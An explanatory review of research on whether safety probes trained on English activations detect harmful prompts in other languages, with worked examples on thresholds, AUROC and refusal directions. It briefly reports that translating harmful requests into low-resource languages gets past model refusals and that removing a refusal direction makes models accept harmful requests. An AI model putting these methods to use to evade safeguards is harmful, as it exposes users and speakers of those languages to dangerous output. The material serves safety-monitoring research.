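# Do safety probes trained on English work in other languages?

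## What it means to use an English-trained probe in another language

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and estimates whether some property is present, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a trained network holds and at which depth, and only later adapted them into safety monitors. Much of their appeal is that they add very little computation, because the model has to produce its internal activity anyway in order to answer. A guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, has to process the whole text again.

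Developers fit and test most safety probes on English. Suppose a developer fits a probe to a few hundred harmful and harmless English prompts and sets it to raise an alarm above a certain score. If a user then writes in Swahili, the probe will still return a score, because the model computes the same kind of numbers for Swahili text as for English. But that score may not separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Researchers check this by applying the probe to a language that was not in its training data, a test they call zero-shot transfer.

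Early work on refusals gave reason for doubt. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less often after they were translated into languages with little training data. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reported the same tendency and noted that it endangers ordinary speakers of those languages as well as helping attackers. Both findings concern the text that models write, whereas a probe is applied to a model's internal activations.

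### Activations and the two standard probes

A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step for token t at layer l in this way:

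h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term comes from a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The result, h(t, l), is the activation, which is the vector for one token at one layer. Because attention excludes later tokens, only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, so many studies use that activation.

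These activation vectors are long. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation, and Aya-Expanse-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe reduces each vector to a single score using a direction, which is a vector in the same space along which the score for a concept rises.

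The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations of harmful prompts, average those of harmless prompts, and subtract:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The score of a new prompt x is then s(x) = h(x)·v, the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, also scale v to length one, which changes the unit of the scores but not their order. None of this requires training in the usual sense. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that subtraction on paired examples cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. If all the prompts are in English, the effect of English on the activations cancels too. The effect of Swahili on a Swahili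 prompt's activations does not cancel, because no Swahili prompt went into either average. If that effect points partly along v or against it, all Swahili scores shift up or down together.

Logistic regression, the other standard probe, learns a weight for each number in the activation and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the probe labels the training examples correctly, and w then serves as the direction. Because the activations are so long, Balani and Panda's probe has more than 3,500 weights but only 450 training prompts. Many boundaries would therefore separate the English examples perfectly, and a penalty on large weights determines which one the fit produces. Perfect scores in English are weak evidence about how the probe will perform in Swahili,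 because boundaries that agree on every English prompt can disagree on prompts elsewhere in the space.

Researchers also add a direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, or remove it, and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. This shows whether the model uses the information along that direction, which a good classification score alone cannot show.

### Ranking prompts and raising alarms

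The developer picks a threshold, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so both rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold.

Most studies of transfer report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio stress that AUROC measures only the order of the scores, not their absolute values. They prefer it to accuracy because accuracy needs a fixed threshold, and no threshold is comparable between difference-of-means and logistic-regression probes, or between data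 that resemble the training set and data that do not. Swahili prompts clearly do not resemble an English training set.

This invented example uses two numbers per activation, where real models have thousands. Two harmful English prompts have activations (5, 3) and (7, 5), and two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The harmful mean is (6, 4) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), so their difference is v = (4, 3). The harmful mean scores 36 and the harmless mean scores 11, and the developer sets the threshold halfway between them, at 23.5. The developer then uses the probe on two Swahili prompts.

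| Prompt | Activation | Score | Alarm at 23.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 3) | 29 | yes |
| English, harmful | (7, 5) | 43 | yes |
| English, harmless | (1, 2) | 10 | no |
| English, harmless | (3, 0) | 12 | no |
| Swahili, harmful | (2, 0) | 8 | no |
| Swahili, harmless | (0, −1) | −3 | no |

The probe ranks the Swahili prompts perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, as in English, but the alarm still misses the harmful Swahili prompt. Lowering the threshold to 5 for both languages would catch it but would also flag both harmless English prompts. A separate Swahili threshold of, say, 2.5 avoids this. Calibration here means setting a threshold to fit the scores of a given language. Computing AUROC over all six prompts together would have revealed the problem. It drops to 0.78 because the harmful Swahili prompt scores below both harmless English ones, leaving only seven of the nine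 harmful–harmless pairs in the right order. The usual practice of computing AUROC separately for each language hides this kind of shift unless researchers also look at the scores themselves.

If the harmful Swahili prompt moves to (−3, 3), its distance from the harmless one grows from a little over two units to five, yet its score is −12 + 9 = −3, the same as the harmless prompt's. The English probe therefore cannot tell the two prompts apart. A probe trained on Swahili examples could do so easily, because the model here represents harm in Swahili along a direction at right angles to the English one. If both Swahili prompts are instead at the same point, the English probe again scores them equally, but no other probe could separate them either. A chance-level result from an English probe is consistent with both arrangements, and only a probe trained on the target language can show which one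 holds.

### The choices behind a transfer result

Any test of transfer requires choosing a layer, the token or tokens whose activations the probe takes, and the source and target languages. Balani and Panda fit a probe on English only and apply it to nine other languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, likewise test transfer from English to four African languages. Other researchers train on more than English. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), for example, train the classifier in *OMNIGUARD* on many languages at once.

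| Study | Fitted on | Tested on | Token position | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balani and Panda | English | nine languages from Spanish to Amharic | last prompt token | highest AUROC on English |
| Oppong and colleagues | English | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | last prompt token | layers 14 to 24, main figures from 16 |
| Aziz and colleagues | ten high-resource languages pooled | 23 languages, including those ten | last token | where removing the direction lowers refusal most |
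| Verma and colleagues | 37 of 73 languages, counting 20 ciphers | all 73 | average over all prompt tokens | where translations resemble each other most |

How well a result applies to a developer who has only English data depends on the source language. Aziz and colleagues used no Swahili data to compute their pooled direction, so its performance in Swahili is zero-shot. But they did use Russian, Chinese and Japanese data, which may have removed some features peculiar to English. In two of their three models, removing the pooled direction reduced refusal more than removing an English-only direction did, and in the third the reduction was about the same. Transfer from a pooled direction is therefore a somewhat easier test than transfer from English.

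Picking the layer by English AUROC keeps the test strict because no data from the target language is used. But the chosen layer suits English, and a different one might have worked better for Swahili. Verma and colleagues instead compare, for each layer, how similar a sentence is to its own translation with how similar it is to unrelated sentences. They take the layer with the largest gap, which was layer 57 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This method needs translated sentences but no labels for harm. The best layer also depends on the test material. When Balani and Panda changed the kind of harmless prompts, the best layer for English in Qwen moved from 13 to 23.

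Results differ on which tokens a probe should read. Across 20 domains, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) obtained a mean AUROC of 0.952 from the last token, 0.885 from the highest-scoring token and 0.853 from the average over all tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried six ways of combining tokens, including a weighted average in which the probe learns the weights. Bajwa and Poesio report that the last token did worse there than either the plain or the learned average. Part of the disagreement may come from the fixed markers in every prompt that show where the user's turn starts and ends. These markers are identical for harmful and harmless prompts, so including them in an average dilutes the difference. They made up 53% of the tokens in one of Bajwa and Poesio's training sets, and Bajwa and Poesio left them out.

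The target prompts are nearly always translations. This keeps the content constant across languages, but translation errors can be mistaken for probe failures. Balani and Panda used machine translation and estimated its quality by translating back into English. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct the machine translations and write versions adapted to local life, which are closer to what a user in Accra or Kano might type.

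Studies usually group results by resource tier, a rough class for how much training text a language has. Developers seldom publish their training data, so Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages: more than 1% is high-resource, 0.1 to 1% is medium and less than 0.1% is low. Other studies define the tiers differently. Yong and colleagues counted Hindi and Arabic as high-resource, while the 2026 studies by Aziz and colleagues and by Balani and Panda counted both as medium. Swahili and Amharic are low-resource in both 2026 studies, so comparing results for those two languages is more reliable than comparing tier averages. The averages also cover few languages, with six in the low-resource tier for Aziz and colleagues and three for Balani and Panda.

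### Refusing, representing and reading

Discussions of multilingual safety often conflate three questions. Does the model refuse a harmful request? Does it represent the request as harmful, meaning that the harm makes its activations differ from those for harmless requests? Can a probe trained on English detect that difference? The answer can be yes to one and no to another, and each failure needs a different fix.

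Refusal is the easiest to observe and the easiest to misread. A model that produces nothing dangerous in Amharic may have declined the request or failed to follow it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked this for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could recover the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English but only 10.0 to 48.4% of the time across four lower-resource languages. Refusals made up 70.1% of their non-harmful answers in English and 23.3 to 60.8% in six other languages, where failure to follow the request accounted for much of the difference. A low rate of harmful output therefore doesn't prove that safety training carried over. A low refusal rate also doesn't prove that the model missed the harm, and the main evidence for this comes from Zhao and colleagues.

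They studied three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared activations at two places: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the fixed markers that follow it before the model begins to reply. At each place they computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model had refused and for harmless requests that it had accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the requests that the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last marker, the refused requests were instead closer to the harmful average and the accepted ones to the harmless average. Removing the markers also reduced refusal of harmful requests, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by less in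 the other two models.

The averages at the end of the instruction give a harmfulness direction, and those at the last marker give a refusal direction. In Llama 2 the cosine between them was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. That alone does not prove that they have different effects, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which harmfulness and refusal should push the answer in opposite ways. After a harmless instruction, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answers from "No" to "Certainly", as if the instruction had become harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". If the two directions carried the same information, both should have pushed the answer the same way.

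Zhao and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and warn that it may not hold for larger models. It also rests on English prompts. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked beyond English, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the open model Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in all six languages, with cosines between 0.04 and 0.15 at a middle layer. They derived the refusal direction from the point in the model's output where it reaches its verdict, rather than from the markers after the prompt, so the agreement with Zhao and colleagues does not depend on using the same token. However, it does depend on a single model, which was built for Indian languages.

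The distinction between harmfulness and refusal affects what an English-trained probe detects, but papers don't apply it consistently. Aziz and colleagues subtract mean harmless from mean harmful activations and call the result a harmfulness direction, though they select the layer by its effect on refusal. Oppong and colleagues call the result of the same subtraction a refusal direction. Balani and Panda cite Zhao and colleagues and say that their probe targets harmfulness, but they use the last token after adding the markers that open the model's reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates. The models that Aziz and colleagues tested refuse about half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. A probe that detects a coming refusal would therefore weaken in those languages too, even if the model represented the harm in a Swahili request as clearly as in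 an English one.

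## How far language models represent the same concept alike in different languages

An English-trained probe can work in Swahili only if harmful text changes the model's activations in much the same direction in both languages. Most research on whether models represent concepts alike across languages studies simple concepts, such as flowers, books and the opposite of "small", rather than safety, because researchers can easily check which of these a model is representing.

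### Decoding and swapping concepts

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, a family of open models whose training text was almost 90% English. They used the logit lens. A model normally converts only the activation from its last layer into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave the French word "fleur", so the correct next word was the Chinese word for flower.

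In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English led from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese from layer 71 onwards. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They are more cautious about concluding that the model translates into English, works in English and translates back, although it looks as if it does, because much of each middle-layer activation pointed in directions that hardly affect the next token. A probe can use the whole activation, including those directions, which the logit lens cannot detect.

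Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby activations, whatever the language, and does much of its processing there. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four models and computed the cosine similarity between each pair's activations at every layer. Because unrelated sentences can also have similar activations, they subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs. Translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers.

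Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the representations that languages share. They subtracted the activation for "Bad" from the activation for "Good" to get a sentiment direction, just as a difference of means gives a harmfulness direction. They then added this English direction to Llama 3's activations while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. It changed the sentiment of the output about as well as a direction built from Spanish or Chinese words. An English-trained probe depends on similar transfer between languages, though sorting individual prompts takes more precision than making a text more positive.

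Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model represents a concept separately from the language expressing it. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and another asks it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. When they copied the last token's activation from the book prompt into the lemon prompt at layers up to 11, the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it produced "lemon" in Italian, and from layer 17 it produced "book" in Italian, so the model determined the output language at earlier layers than the concept.

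This result fits two accounts. The model might add a concept part and a language part, so that the activation for concept C in language ℓ is

z(C, ℓ) = z(C) + z(ℓ)

A language model might use one representation of "book" across languages, or it might represent the German and Spanish words as different things and translate between each pair of languages separately. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging a concept's activations over five prompts, each with different languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part, z(C), and a language part, the average still contains z(C). If the two parts are entangled, the average should be a mixture that the model cannot use. When they patched in the average, the model gave the right Chinese word an even higher probability than with an activation from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages produced no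 such gain. The improvement also appeared in five other models.

If the same sum described harmful prompts, it would give the exact size of the shift in a probe's Swahili scores. For a difference-of-means direction v from English prompts, which contains only concept parts, a Swahili prompt's score would differ from that of its English translation by

v·(z(Swahili) − z(English))

This number is the same for every prompt, so the ranking would carry over completely. The threshold would carry over only if the number were zero, as it would be if the concept and language parts were at right angles. Dumas and colleagues mention this possibility, but their averaging test does not check for it.

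Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using features, units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features led to the answer when the prompt asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

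Swapping features in the original model confirmed that they affect its answers. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the features that track the prompt's language changed the answer's language but not its meaning. The synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' natural strength, so it is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

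Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. As a broader check, they ran paragraphs on many topics and their translations through the model and measured how many active features each paragraph shared with its translation. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more often.

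### Which layers a probe should use

These experiments suggest that models process text in three stages. The early layers deal with the surface of the text, for example by joining the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. The middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share. The late layers turn that meaning into words of a particular language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages and language-specific decoding in the later layers.

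A probe that has to work in several languages should therefore use the middle layers, and tests on ordinary tasks support this. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained probes to estimate whether a model's answer is correct and applied them to languages that were not in their training data, where the middle layers worked best. Ramos Fernandez (2026), in *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, trained probes to detect whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers filtered out non-English text, the English probe still did very well on English at the final layer, with an F1 of 0.90 (a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms). On other languages, however, English-trained probes did better in the middle layers than in the late ones.

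A layer that gives excellent results in English may be too late in the model for a probe to transfer to other languages, and you can't tell this from English labels alone. Verma and colleagues' U-Score offers one way to choose a layer without relying on English accuracy, by comparing activations for translated sentences. A layer can also be too early. In the translation prompts that Dumas and colleagues used, the concept reached the last token only at around layer 16 of 32. Harm may be represented even later, because it can depend on a whole request rather than a single noun.

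### What languages do not share

The shared middle layers can favor one language, and which one seems to depend on the training data. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, Wu and colleagues found that its activations from layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, activations for English text were closer to Chinese. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no clear central language, but its activations for a text and its translation were still similar. Harrasse and colleagues found the same shared structure even in models that they trained without any English.

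If the representations that languages share lie close to English, this could help a probe trained on English. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, 2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and found that those trained on English transferred better than those trained on other languages. They suggest that the large share of English in the models' training data could explain this.

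Models also have neurons (individual units inside the MLP) that are active mainly for one language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) located such neurons for 21 languages in Llama, Mistral and Aya models. They were concentrated in the deeper layers, as expected from the three-stage picture, and were more specialised for languages with non-Latin scripts. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found more of them for Persian and Danish than for English. Neither Persian nor Danish is among the languages with the least training data, so this comparison is weak evidence about Amharic or Twi.

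Disabling parts of a model shows how much each language depends on them. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) set to zero the parameters that mattered most for all three languages it studied, which raised the models' error in predicting the next word by several orders of magnitude. Zeroing the parameters specific to one language did more selective damage. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) found that some neurons serve several languages but not all. Switching these off together with a language's own neurons hurt performance in that language more than switching off its own neurons alone.

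Each language thus relies on a large shared part of the model and a smaller part of its own. If some of the difference between harmful and harmless Amharic prompts lies in the smaller part, a probe trained on English has no examples to learn it from. There is also no easy fix inside the model. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that adjusting language-specific neurons while the model ran improved accuracy in low-resource languages by less than one percentage point.

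The evidence for shared representations also comes mostly from easy cases. Wendler and colleagues chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, and describe their tasks as "toy-like". Dumas and colleagues say that they tested only very simple concepts and that more complex ones might behave differently. The languages in these experiments were mostly well-resourced, such as French, Chinese and Russian. Harmful intent in Hausa is a harder case because Hausa is less well-resourced and intent is a more complex concept, since the same words can be harmful or harmless depending on what the user wants to do.

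### Probes for grammar and confidence

Probes for ordinary linguistic concepts are closer to safety probes, since they use the same kind of classifier. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical number, gender and tense using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Removing only the features that several languages share lowered the accuracy of grammar classifiers to near chance across languages. The classifiers must therefore have relied mainly on shared features, although features tied to refusal may not be as stable.

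Results are weaker when a probe has to cross languages without new training. Wang and colleagues trained their probe on English sentences and on copies that they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then applied it to collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in six other languages, with these AUROCs:

| Model | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
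|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Every value is above chance, but most would be far too low for a probe to serve as an alarm. The values are low partly because the language changes and partly because natural grammatical errors are rarely as crude as the damage in the training sentences. The larger model of each pair did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which covers six languages and five models, also found that fewer probes succeeded across languages than within one. The size of the drop differed substantially between models.

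*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) tested whether grammatical distance between languages explains such drops, using probes for subject–verb agreement in 17 languages on the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. Transfer fell as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even on their own languages, and these four were among the five most distant in the sample. Leaving them out roughly halved the share of the variation that distance explained, from 43% to 22%. It also narrowed the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself, so Rahbar concludes that the data cannot separate the two causes. For safety probes, this is another reason to train a comparison probe on the target language before attributing a poor result to transfer.

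*Shared Doubt* is unusual in measuring ranking separately from calibration, which is how well the probe's probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. Ranking got worse as languages grew more distant from the training language. Calibration followed distance less closely and depended more on how much the model's accuracy differed between the training and test languages. A harm probe could therefore rank prompts well in a language close to English and still need a different threshold there.

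### Model size, training data and resource level

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its internal representations between languages than a smaller model does. The difference was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs with different writing systems. Together with Wang and colleagues' results, this suggests that tests on small open models may underestimate how well probes transfer between languages in larger models. However, neither comparison includes a low-resource language, and models of different sizes often differ in other ways too.

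The mix of training data also affects how much a model's representations are shared across languages, but adding translated text seems to have a limited effect. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares four models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, with translated text making up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the data. All four developed partly shared representations, including the one with no added translations. The translations may have sped up sharing early in training, and they reduced the number of language-specific neurons.

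*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Qwen2.5-7B used many of the same heads across languages, whereas Phi-3.5 was more specialised for English. As the researchers added more low-resource languages, the share of heads common to all the languages fell. Some of this fall is to be expected, because a head is less likely to be common to every language when there are more of them.

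The clearest evidence on how the amount of training data affects similarity between languages comes from models that each learned only one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared such models after training on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text. It measured similarity with CKA, which is high when sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Similarity rose with every increase in training text. English models also aligned with models of Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic. Weak sharing of concepts in a low-resource language may therefore be partly due to scarce data rather than the language itself.

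### Why similar activations do not guarantee transfer

A high similarity score can be poor evidence that a probe will work in another language. The English and Amharic models in the same study were trained separately, so a direction in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. An English probe's scores would be meaningless on the Amharic model, however high the CKA, because CKA compares only how sentences are arranged relative to each other. Languages within a single multilingual model do share a set of directions, but similar activations can still fall on opposite sides of a probe's decision boundary.

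A probe can classify a prompt and its translation differently even when their activations have a high cosine similarity. Suppose a harmful English prompt has the activation (100, 1), its Swahili translation has (100, −1), and the probe flags any prompt whose second number is positive. The cosine similarity is 0.9998, but the probe flags only the English prompt. Subtracting a baseline, as Wu and colleagues did, removes the similarity that all sentences share. But translations also share a topic and many details, which can keep their activations close even if the activations differ in the small component that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

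Ramos Fernandez found that linear probes trained on Japanese could clearly detect the relation between Japanese sentences, with an F1 of 0.82 at Olmo's final layer, but probes trained on English, Spanish or Dutch did poorly on Japanese at every depth. Japanese-trained probes did work in the other three languages in the middle layers. The Japanese version of the test has different labels for 13.4% of the sentence pairs, but this would affect transfer in both directions. Multilingual training did not clearly help. Tiny Aya Global was trained on data that included all four languages, yet transfer was erratic and often worse than always guessing the most common label. Because F1 depends on a fixed decision boundary, the failures on Japanese could come from a shift in the probe's scores or from the model representing the relation along a different direction in Japanese.

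## The view that a safety direction found in English serves other languages

The most optimistic view of English-trained probes is that a model uses one safety direction for all its languages. English would just be a convenient language to find it in, because most labelled safety data is in English. If this view is right, changing a direction found in English should change how often the model refuses harmful requests in German or Thai, and changing one found in Thai should do the same in English. Directions found in different languages should also be nearly parallel, and a detector trained on some languages should work on others. There is evidence for each prediction, though more of it concerns refusal than detection.

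### Finding a refusal direction in 14 languages

The main evidence comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that trained the grammaticality probes. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to translate English prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. The harmful prompts came from three public collections of requests that a chat model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

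The prompts are the same in every language, so differences between languages cannot come from the content, but they can come from the translation. To check the translations, Wang and colleagues translated the harmful test prompts back into English and measured how close they were in meaning to the originals, on a scale where 100 is identical. The scores ranged from 91.4 for Dutch to 72.4 for Yoruba, so the Yoruba results are the most likely to reflect translation errors.

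For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless prompts from the average on 128 harmful ones, the same calculation used for a difference-of-means probe. They did this at every layer and at several tokens after the user's instruction, then kept the direction with the strongest effect on refusal. A developer building a detector would instead keep the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which may be a different direction.

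Before computing the averages, they also removed some of the harmful prompts. Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, usually with "I" in English and "Ich" in German. If p is the total probability that the model gives to such openings, the refusal score is

refusal score = log(p) − log(1 − p)

The score is zero when p is 0.5, about 1.4 when p is 0.8, and about −0.8 when p is 0.3. Wang and colleagues dropped every harmful prompt with a negative score, which left only those that the model was inclined to refuse. This makes sense in a study of refusal, but a safety monitor matters most for the harmful prompts that the model does not refuse, and the filter removes those. It also removes more prompts in languages where the model refuses less, so the remaining examples in those languages are less typical.

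### Changing refusal in one language with a direction from another

Wang and colleagues first measured how often unmodified models answered 572 harmful prompts in each language. They translated the replies into English and used WildGuard, a guard model, to judge whether each one was a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 82.9% in Yoruba and 29.2% in Korean, its next-worst language. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B also answered far more of them in Yoruba than in any other language. Some of the Yoruba replies may have been confused rather than dangerous, but Yoruba was the only language that Wang and colleagues classed as clearly misaligned. Their title refers to "safety-aligned languages", meaning those in which models refuse fairly reliably, so the title's claim does not cover every language.

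Removing the English direction's influence from models in four families made them accept many more harmful requests in all the safety-aligned languages, including those written in other scripts. The English direction must therefore capture something that refusal in those languages depends on.

Transfer from English alone could mean that English has a special role, which would fit the finding that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts in a form close to English words. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Each affected refusal about as strongly in the other safety-aligned languages, in all three models tested. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The shared mechanism might still lie closer to English than to other languages, but that would not be a disadvantage for someone using an English-trained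 probe.

Strengthening the directions from English, German and Thai cut the share of harmful prompts that the models answered to nearly zero in most languages. With the English direction, Gemma answered none in most languages, but it still answered 28% in Yoruba, down from nearly 60%. These figures cover only harmful prompts, and a model that refused every prompt would also score 0%.

Yoruba was also an exception as a source language. A direction computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen, which seldom refuse in Yoruba, and somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often. This suggests that a direction transfers well when the model refuses reliably in the source language. English meets that condition in all three models, which is encouraging for developers with only English data, but they still can't infer how well the direction will work in a language where the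 model seldom refuses.

### Parallel directions and weaker separation

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues compared the directions found in different languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and in Llama-3.1-8B they were most alike around layer 12. This agrees with the evidence that languages share most in the middle layers.

But directions can be parallel even if harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart in one language than in another. Wang and colleagues measured how distinct the two groups were with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be the average distance to prompts of the same kind and b the average distance to prompts of the other kind:

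silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all prompts is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table lists these scores alongside the share of harmful prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Measure | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful prompts answered | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
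| Llama-3.1-8B | silhouette | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harmful prompts answered | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | silhouette | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | harmful prompts answered | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | silhouette | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, by a wide margin in Llama and a narrow one in Gemma. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts is a key reason why harmful prompts succeed in other languages. The Yoruba scores don't fit this explanation well. Llama's score is higher in Yoruba than in German, yet the model answers 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts lie close together, which raises the score even though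 they are not far from the harmless ones.

A probe can work even when the silhouette score is low, because the score uses distances in the whole activation space and a probe uses only one direction. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (5, 0) and (5, 10), and two harmless ones have (1, 0) and (1, 10). The first coordinate separates the two kinds perfectly, so a difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of 1. But each prompt is 10 units from the other prompt of its kind and only about 7.4 units, on average, from those of the other kind, so the silhouette score is −0.26. In real activations, differences in topic or style could have the same effect as the second coordinate.

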